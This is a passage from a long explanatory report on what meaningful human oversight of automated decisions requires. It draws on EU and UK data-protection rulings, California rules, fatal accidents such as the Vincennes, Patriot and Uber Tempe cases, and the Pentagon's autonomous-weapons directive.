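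The rulings also covered decisions with less obvious consequences than losing an account. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the processes the court regarded as automated decisions include assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud probability scores. A single unfavourable ride allocation costs a driver very little, but the software allocates rides all day.

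In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for every further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The penalties were for failing to give two drivers the information that the appeal court had ordered it to provide, not for closing their accounts. Uber argued that it had to protect trade secrets and that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* entry.

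In a newer Dutch lawsuit, the foundation WIE International is claiming on behalf of Uber drivers in seven countries. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, alleges that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention, and that no exception to Article 22 applies. It cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In a British dataset, the share was 66.7% and the average loss £5,337. These are the claimant's figures, and no court has yet tested them in this case. If the allegations about the software are right, Uber can't argue that a human reviewed the decisions, and the dispute will depend on whether the effects on drivers are significant enough for Article 22 to apply and whether automation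 was necessary for the contract.

### The score and the signature

In the SCHUFA case, the machine and the person were at different companies. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that predicts whether people will repay loans. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

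The data protection authority in Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ took the authority to court in Wiesbaden, and that court asked the CJEU whether the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The first condition was that there be a decision, and the Court found that concept broad enough to include a calculated probability. The second was met because SCHUFA's scoring was automatic and nobody disputed that it was profiling. The third concerned the effect on the person, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse loan applications from consumers with insufficient scores in almost all cases.

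The Court then considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain it but couldn't, since it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. Applicants would have no way to get the explanation they were entitled to. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that firms would circumvent Article 22.

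The judgment depends on where one draws the loop, as with the pilot and the missile. A bank employee who signs the refusal is in the loop for the loan, but nobody at SCHUFA weighs up the score before it reaches the bank. The Court treated the score as a decision in itself, so the employee's signature doesn't affect whether SCHUFA must comply with Article 22. SCHUFA needs an exception, and the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provides one, as the law firm Michalsons explains.

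The reach of this reasoning is less clear. The Court stressed that three parties were involved. If a bank calculates its own scores and its own staff sign the refusals, there is no outside agency that could escape its duties, so more depends on the regulators' test of meaningful involvement. Hamburg's data protection commissioner nonetheless saw wider implications and, on the day of the judgment, compared credit agencies to AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. Two weeks later, Austria's highest administrative court applied the judgment to a public employment service whose software estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups. A lower court had found Article 22 inapplicable because counsellors made the final decision. The higher court sent the case back for a closer look at how far the estimate determined what the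 counsellors did.

"Draws strongly" is also hard to measure. Suppose a bank's software recommends 1,000 refusals, 20 of them mistaken. A reviewer who catches every mistake will agree with the software in 98% of cases, and one who reads nothing will agree in 100%. The two reviewers differ only on the 20 mistakes, and the bank may not know which cases those are. Experiments since 2019 have avoided this problem by using cases with known answers. A high rate of agreement is a good reason to question a review, but it doesn't prove that the reviewer isn't checking the cases.

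### What a signature still buys

Even with these rulings, people lose several rights when a human meaningfully reviews their case before the decision. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, but in the Uber and Ola cases the Amsterdam court held that this right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. Where the right applied, Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight at an aggregated level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons, and they couldn't withhold everything as a trade secret.

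Metikoš objects to the limit. The GDPR grants the information "at least in those cases", and he argues that this wording, in English and in French, can also cover partly automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had granted a request for such information in 2020 even though the decision wasn't solely automated. Metikoš also argues that software may play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and that the people affected then have just as much interest in knowing how it works. He accepts that the court's reading is understandable because the provision is unclear.

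The CJEU has since strengthened the right for people who face solely automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a telephone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. These requirements also make solely automated decisions more expensive for firms, which gives them another reason to add a person to the process.

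The EU's AI Act narrows the gap by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, whether or not a person signed them. Its Article 14, on human oversight, regulates how those systems are designed rather than the rights of the person affected.

### Britain and Brussels loosen the rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so the regulators' test has become part of the statute. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

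The Act also removed the general prohibition, so organisations can make solely automated decisions about people in most circumstances. Strict conditions remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention, so much of the protection now comes after the decision instead of before it.

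A British firm now has less to gain from a token signature, because it can often automate the decision openly. But more people will get a human review only if they ask for one. Someone who doesn't know that software made the decision, or is too ill or busy to complain, will not get one, and for that person the duty to inform matters more than the right to a review.

The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, in a package of amendments to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. (The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 came from a separate proposal.) The change would reword Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and would keep the three existing exceptions. A firm could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. At present a firm has trouble arguing that automation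 is necessary when a loan officer could do the job. The proposal keeps the word "solely", but it would make the contract exception easier to use and so, like the British Act, give firms less reason to add a token review. The new wording becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree to it.

### California's three approaches

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but California has gone further than most states. Its privacy agency completed regulations on automated decision-making technology in 2025. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and businesses that already use the technology for such decisions have until January 2027 to comply. They must give people notice and, with exceptions, a chance to opt out. Under one exception, a business can refuse opt-outs if it offers an appeal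 to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. As in Europe, a human may be involved either before the decision or after it.

The regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, and they define substantial replacement as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is more exact than the European guidelines, particularly on the need to understand the output. However, an earlier draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human's decision, and the agency dropped that part. A business with competent reviewers is outside the rules even if they nearly always follow the software, whereas SCHUFA's scores fell under Article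 22 in that situation.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, regulates health insurance more directly. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issues may deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. This rule applies whether or not software would otherwise have acted alone. The professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers can still let software approve claims, which makes sense if the law's purpose is to prevent wrongful refusals.

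Cigna's reviewers were already doctors, so requiring a doctor alone would have changed nothing. The duty to consider the patient's history is the useful part, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't have fulfilled it. But the Act applies only to decisions about medical necessity, and an insurer might argue that refusing a claim over mismatched codes is a different kind of decision.

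In September 2026, California adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill on the same subject in October 2025. The vetoed bill would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. Employers that relied *primarily* on software would have needed a human reviewer to gather and examine other relevant information. A manager's signature alone would not have met that requirement, even if the manager had full authority to keep the worker on.

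## Accidents with a human in charge, and who was blamed, from 1988

Investigators of fatal accidents check whether the person in charge had the information, time and authority to decide differently from the machine, which are also the criteria for a reviewer under data protection law. They can often reconstruct events to the second, because ships and cars record what their equipment detected and which controls people used.

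### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and guides missiles to them. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, was in the loop because the launch required him to turn a firing key. His regional commander had agreed to the firing, provided the ship warned the aircraft first.

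According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, one of its guns was out of action, and hard turns were shaking equipment loose in the control room. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation as head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

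The crew thought an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them. They had identified it as an F-14 from one brief military identification signal. An operator had left his equipment aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. A crew member then tagged the airliner as an F-14 on the large screens that the captain used. Altitude was shown on the smaller consoles but not on those screens. The ship's data had the airliner climbing throughout, but a petty officer kept calling out that it was descending. Rogers's main adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the console directly in front of him. One officer jumped up and suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

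This was nearly the reverse of automation bias. The computer had the right altitude, but the crew believed each other instead. The investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. But the screens did contribute by displaying an operator's mistake as an established fact.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude would have settled the question, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe recommended a better display, but if he was right about the altitude, one might not have saved the airliner.

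Crowe's first public account had been wrong on several of these points. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that he had described the plane as diving at more than 500 mph outside its air corridor. The investigation found that it was climbing at a lower speed inside the corridor.

The investigation found no negligent or culpable conduct by naval personnel, and Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Crist had reported an administrative censure of one person, but the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a memo instructing him to withdraw it. To settle Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting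 liability.

### The Patriot batteries, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing the two crew members of a British Tornado in March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 in April.

According to MIT Technology Review, Patriot crews work from a screen that shows the computer's conclusions as icons. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, according to the British accident summary. They could authorise the launch or withhold it, but they had little evidence for doubting the computer's classification.

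It is less clear how much control the battery crew had in the F/A-18 case. In his book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recounts that a commander ordered the launchers from standby to "ready", meaning only to prepare for a possible launch. The battery was in automatic-fire mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With up to 62 firing units in the field, batteries had potentially millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone. The electronic system for telling friend from foe also performed very poorly, as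 it had in many exercises.

The British defence ministry's findings on the Tornado included a failure of the aircraft's own identification system and an inexperienced American crew that relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the plane (The Register, 2004). According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had faded.

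The British inquiry accepted that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed their rules for self-defence, and neither shooting led to a prosecution. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, along with new software, displays and training. Without those additions, operators would see the same icon and have the same minute to decide, so they could do little with more authority.

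### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the car from a Volvo. The car's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was on the loop. She could take over at any time by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a knob. Uber's procedures told her to keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. A tablet showed her the route and the car's movement but gave no warning about Herzberg.

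The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
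| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier path at each change | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds its first alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken over |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Steers left |

The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Engineers had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the pause, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if this could prevent the crash altogether. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its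 system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for Vasquez to act on, but her job was to watch the road without waiting for one. She would have had a clear view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to the show and had been looking at work messages on another phone.

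The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators, yet in less than a year it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, while other companies such as Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019).

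### What the driving levels ask of people

Many ordinary drivers now supervise automated driving, much as Vasquez did. People usually describe this role using the six levels of J3016, a standard that the engineering association SAE International first published in 2014.

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | May give warnings or brake briefly | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
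| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch constantly and step in without being asked |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Stay ready to take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and gets itself to safety if something fails | Nothing while those conditions last |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

At Level 2 the driver has to notice problems, including any the car fails to detect. A Level 3 system has to detect problems and alert the driver to take over, so the driver may look away from the road until then. A driver who watches a film is neglecting the task at Level 2 but may be using the system as intended at Level 3, if local law allows it.

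An automation level describes what designers intend the finished system to do. A prototype intended for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a test driver watches it as closely as a driver must watch a Level 2 system. An outsider who knew only the level would have known very little about what Uber needed Vasquez to do.

Drivers of Level 3 cars are spared the constant watching that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain, but they may still have to take over suddenly. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been reading typically needed about 6 seconds, but some took around 20. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping gives drivers at least 10 seconds before the car treats them as unresponsive and starts an emergency stop procedure. That is enough for a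 typical driver in the study but not for the slowest, so a safe Level 3 car has to cope with a driver who never responds.

### The moral crumple zone

When such a system fails, the blame may fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared this human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers. Her main cases were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

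The military accidents don't fit this pattern very well. The people nearest the missiles were not punished, and in the Patriot case official criticism focused on equipment, procedures and training. The armed forces were investigating their own people, who had acted in combat, which may explain some of the leniency.

The Tempe prosecution fits much better. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime, and it never faced criminal charges. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

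But Vasquez did have some control, since she could have looked up and braked. This makes her a weaker example of Elish's claim than an operator whose instruments were misleading. Uber had more control over the risk months earlier, when it chose the braking rules and took the second operator out of the car. Many people made those decisions, and none of the decisions was a crime in itself, whereas watching a screen at the wheel is easy to describe to a jury. The case supports Elish's argument about who takes the blame, but only partly supports her argument about control.

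A civil jury divided the blame differently in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was responsible for watching the road. He dropped his phone, and while he was reaching for it the car ran through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who had been standing beside it.

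Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, done too little to keep them attentive, and oversold what it could do. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

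The jury still put most of the blame on the driver, the nearest person, but it also held Tesla liable. It treated a driver's inattention as something manufacturers should anticipate, much as the NTSB had in Uber's case. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and no appeal court had considered the case by then. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal, which would take the case to the Eleventh Circuit. A ruling there could set a precedent for later cases, which a jury's verdict doesn't do.

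### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which doesn't use the SAE levels, tries to settle responsibility before a crash happens. A government authority decides whether a car can drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. If the authority decides it can, a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, becomes responsible for how the car drives.

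Some of these cars will still need a person who can take over. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge. While the system is driving, the user-in-charge can't be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They are still responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts, and must stay fit to drive.

If the car needs the user-in-charge to take over, it must issue a "transition demand" and allow enough time for a response. Once that time runs out, the user-in-charge has the legal responsibilities of a driver again, even if they haven't touched the wheel. The car must also be able to deal safely with a user-in-charge who fails to respond.

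The company faces fines and can lose its authorisation if the car doesn't drive as it should, and hiding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. An earlier law, from 2018, makes the insurer pay an injured victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim therefore doesn't have to prove which software fault or moment of distraction caused the crash.

This removes much of the moral crumple zone, but a user who responds to a warning a few seconds late could still be prosecuted. Whether that is fair would depend on how good the warning was. The Act also doesn't protect a driver in McGee's position, because a Level 2 system isn't self-driving under its test. It does restrict marketing that could make drivers think such a system is self-driving. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

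Cars that need no user-in-charge will have a licensed operator, a company that looks after the journey and deals with problems such as breakdowns. Driverless taxi companies in the United States already employ people to do some of this work.

### Advice from a distance

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one assistant for every 43 cars. About half of the assistants worked in the Philippines. They can't watch every car, and Waymo doesn't ask them to. When a situation is unclear, the car sends an assistant a question with images, the assistant answers, and the software continues to drive. The company said the assistants give advice and don't steer the cars.

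Remote assistants' answers can still decide what a car does. According to the NTSB's preliminary report on an incident in Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus was still displaying its stop signs. Nobody was steering remotely, but the assistant was in the loop for that decision because the car had waited for the answer and then acted on it.

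Vasquez had to notice a problem by herself, after many uneventful trips, and could take full control of the car. A remote assistant, by contrast, is told when there is a question and usually has a moment to consider it, because the car has stopped or slowed down. But the assistant sees only what the car sends and can't help with a hazard that the software hasn't recognised. If Uber's car had depended on remote assistance, nothing would have triggered a request about Herzberg until 1.2 seconds before impact, far too late for an answer.

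The arrangement may also change who takes the blame, since the person closest to the decision could be an employee in another country whom passengers never see. A company would find it hard to present that person as the driver. Markey reported in March 2026 that the companies he had questioned wouldn't say how often their cars needed help from such employees.

### The accidents that didn't happen

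Investigators study crashes, so their cases are a poor guide to how often human supervision works. Suppose operators prevented 99 of every 100 collisions that a test car would otherwise have. Investigators would study the one that happened and find an operator who failed. If operators prevented only 10 of every 100, each report would look much the same.

Crash records occasionally include a case where an operator may have prevented a worse accident. The NTSB's report on Tempe lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode. In one, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle, swerved, and hit a parked car. The possible head-on collision was recorded only because the operator damaged something while avoiding it. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside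 crosswalks. Nobody can tell from the crash reports how many of those people an operator saved.

The same is true of Patriot. The Register quotes a reporter who happened to be travelling with the unit and was in a command post when a technician from Raytheon, the system's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" If the crew had fired on a friendly aircraft, there would have been an official investigation.

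Counting takeovers helps somewhat. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report when their drivers take control, but a cautious driver may take over when the car would have continued safely. To find out whether a takeover prevented a crash, someone has to reconstruct or simulate what the car would have done next, as Volvo did for Tempe. Companies have much less reason to do this for a drive that ended safely.

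## The loop in weapons policy and the United States directive, from 2012

### Two documents in one week

Patriot and Aegis can fire without waiting for an operator in some modes. The Pentagon had no general policy on such weapons until November 2012, when it issued a directive two days after a campaign group called for a ban on the most autonomous kind.

In its report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) urged governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies acquired them. It argued that machines lack the human qualities that can keep a soldier from killing civilians, and that victims would struggle to hold anyone accountable. The report's definitions, which DiNapoli quotes, divide robotic weapons into three groups. Weapons with a human in the loop select targets and use force only on a human command, those with a human on the loop do so under an operator who can override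 them, and those with a human out of the loop do so without any human input. Human Rights Watch also counted weapons with very limited supervision as out of the loop.

The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, is an internal order to the armed forces and does not use the word "loop". Its central definition, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, described an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", where "engage" means attack. The Pentagon wanted to identify weapons that its own senior officials should examine first, whereas Human Rights Watch wanted to identify weapons that governments should ban.

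### The three classes

The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), has three classes that roughly match the three positions.

| Class in the directive | Who selects the target | The operator's power after activation | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Varies; the operator has already authorised an attack on this target | In the loop |
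| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Stop | On the loop |
| Autonomous, without such supervision | The weapon | Possibly none; people have set limits beforehand | Out of the loop |

The middle row describes a subset of autonomous weapons, not a halfway stage towards autonomy. Under the directive, a ship's defences that pick their own targets are autonomous even if a sailor is ready to switch them off.

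A semi-autonomous weapon may, by itself, detect and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. The class also includes missiles that search for their target only after launch, provided the crew uses tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only what the operator selected. Selecting a target therefore doesn't guarantee that the missile will hit it.

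A supervised weapon must be designed to let its operator intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This doesn't guarantee that the operator can veto the first shot. A defensive gun could fire at the wrong aircraft before anyone reacted and still meet the definition if the operator could stop it soon enough afterwards. How soon the operator must be able to stop it depends on how much damage is considered unacceptable.

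### Who has to approve the weapon

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second.

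Before development, the officials check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise judgement over the use of force. The weapon must be able to finish its attack within the time and area those users intend, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. The officials also consider the risk to people and things that aren't targets, the plans for testing, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the finished weapon, its controls and the training for using it work in realistic conditions.

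Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their users intend them to act autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles or occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only equipment as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again with only equipment as targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of jamming.

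These weapons still go through the ordinary purchasing process and a legal review. The exemption for defence makes sense given the time condition for a veto, because a crew facing a volley of missiles may not have time to approve each shot. Weapons restricted to equipment can still endanger people, because aircraft count as equipment and can have crews aboard, as the Patriot losses in 2003 showed.

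The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or software that isn't part of a weapon system.

According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed. Outsiders can read the questions reviewers must consider but can't judge how strict the reviewers are.

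### What "appropriate" leaves open

Many people take the directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", to mean that a human will approve every strike. An article in War Room (2026), an online journal of the US Army War College, quotes former deputy defence secretary Kathleen Hicks as saying there is "always a human responsible for the use of force". The article treats her position as a policy of keeping a "human in the loop" for lethal decisions.

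The directive doesn't contain that rule. Its standard applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and an autonomous weapon by definition can attack without further input from an operator. If "appropriate" judgement meant approving each strike, a weapon used autonomously could never meet the standard, and there would be no point in having three officials review it. People must therefore be able to meet the standard another way, such as by deciding where the weapon operates, for how long and against what. Hicks's statement fits this reading, because a commander who sends out a weapon can be responsible for everything it attacks without having approved any particular target.

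American diplomats have defended the vagueness. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, they said that the right level of judgement depends on the environment in which a weapon operates, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). They have a point, because a crew that must approve every shot at 30 incoming missiles may lose the ship, while a drone that hunts vehicles near a town raises questions that nobody could settle before launch.

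The directive gives no minimum for either case. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as it had been in 2012, and the Arms Control Association noted that the newer text doesn't explain it. Officials who approve a weapon can therefore call almost any arrangement appropriate, and critics have no definition to cite against them.

Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the American military doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons. It adds that no reports contradict this, but that the Pentagon hasn't directly confirmed it. The directive alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't ban such weapons or show whether the three officials have ever approved one.

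### What changed in 2023

An official described the 2023 version as "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, reviewed the new version line by line in *NOTEWORTHY* and confirmed that the phrase about human judgement and the core definition of an autonomous weapon stayed the same. The drafters replaced "human operator" with "operator", but the glossary defines an operator as a person.

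The 2012 text required weapons to finish an attack within a certain time, and one of the smaller changes in the new text requires them to finish it within a certain geographical area too. Scharre takes this to mean that the department can't field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and space. The change strengthens people's ability to set limits, which is their main control over a weapon they can't contact after launch.

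The 2023 text somewhat weakened people's power to stop a weapon. Under the 2012 exemption for defensive systems, people had to be in the same place as the weapon, so somebody could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text lets operators supervise a base's defences over a network and extends the exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. An operator 50 miles away may have the same stop button as one beside the weapon, but it works only while the network connection does, and an enemy has reason to jam that connection.

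An approved weapon now also needs a new review if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if commanders want to use it on different targets or in a different environment. If a weapon doesn't need senior approval, purchasing staff must record why. Previously, nothing in the purchasing process forced them to consider the question. However, testing now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will behave as expected, where the old text used the stronger word "ensure". Any one of the approving officials can also request a waiver, whereas the 2012 wording suggested that they had to request it together.

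Scharre considers the new definition of "specific target groups" the most significant clarification. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, but the term "specific target groups" had no definition until 2023. The directive now gives examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes general classes or types of target. An operator who tells a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has therefore not selected a specific target group.

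### The Harpy

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, shows the effect of that exclusion. It is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect and attack enemy radar transmitters by itself.

The people who launch a Harpy choose an area and know it will attack radars, but they don't select a particular radar. Under the 2023 wording, "radars in this area" is a class of target, so the Harpy is autonomous. It also isn't a defensive system, so an American equivalent would need senior review. Just Security calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

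A homing missile with a seeker that switches on late may look similar to the Harpy in flight, but its operator chose a particular aircraft to attack. If the enemy switches on a radar beside a hospital after the Harpy's launch, nobody will judge whether to attack that radar unless someone can recall the drone.

### A drone that waits for permission

A weapon that is able to act alone may still wait for a person. Just Security gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate an attack as a group. Anduril has advertised them as having an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that once a drone has found a possible target, the operator must decide whether to attack or abort.

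If that account is right, the operator authorises each attack and is in the loop. Military procedure makes the drone semi-autonomous in use, although its engineering would allow more autonomy.

Suppose the software of such a drone has a setting that skips the operator's consent. If the armed forces plan to use this setting, the drone has an autonomous mode and needs senior review, even if crews will nearly always leave the setting off. If nobody plans to use it, the drone appears to be exempt, because the directive's exemption depends on the modes in which people intend the weapon to act autonomously.

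Commanders can't legitimately turn off a drone's consent step later just because radio links keep failing. The directive makes them responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies a weapon beyond its approval. This restricts what people may do, but the drone would still fly and attack with the consent step turned off, and an observer on the ground couldn't tell which setting its crew had chosen.

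### The tanks that scatter

Just Security argues that the Pentagon should say more about what a "specific target group" is. In its example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance found 20 minutes before launch. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover.

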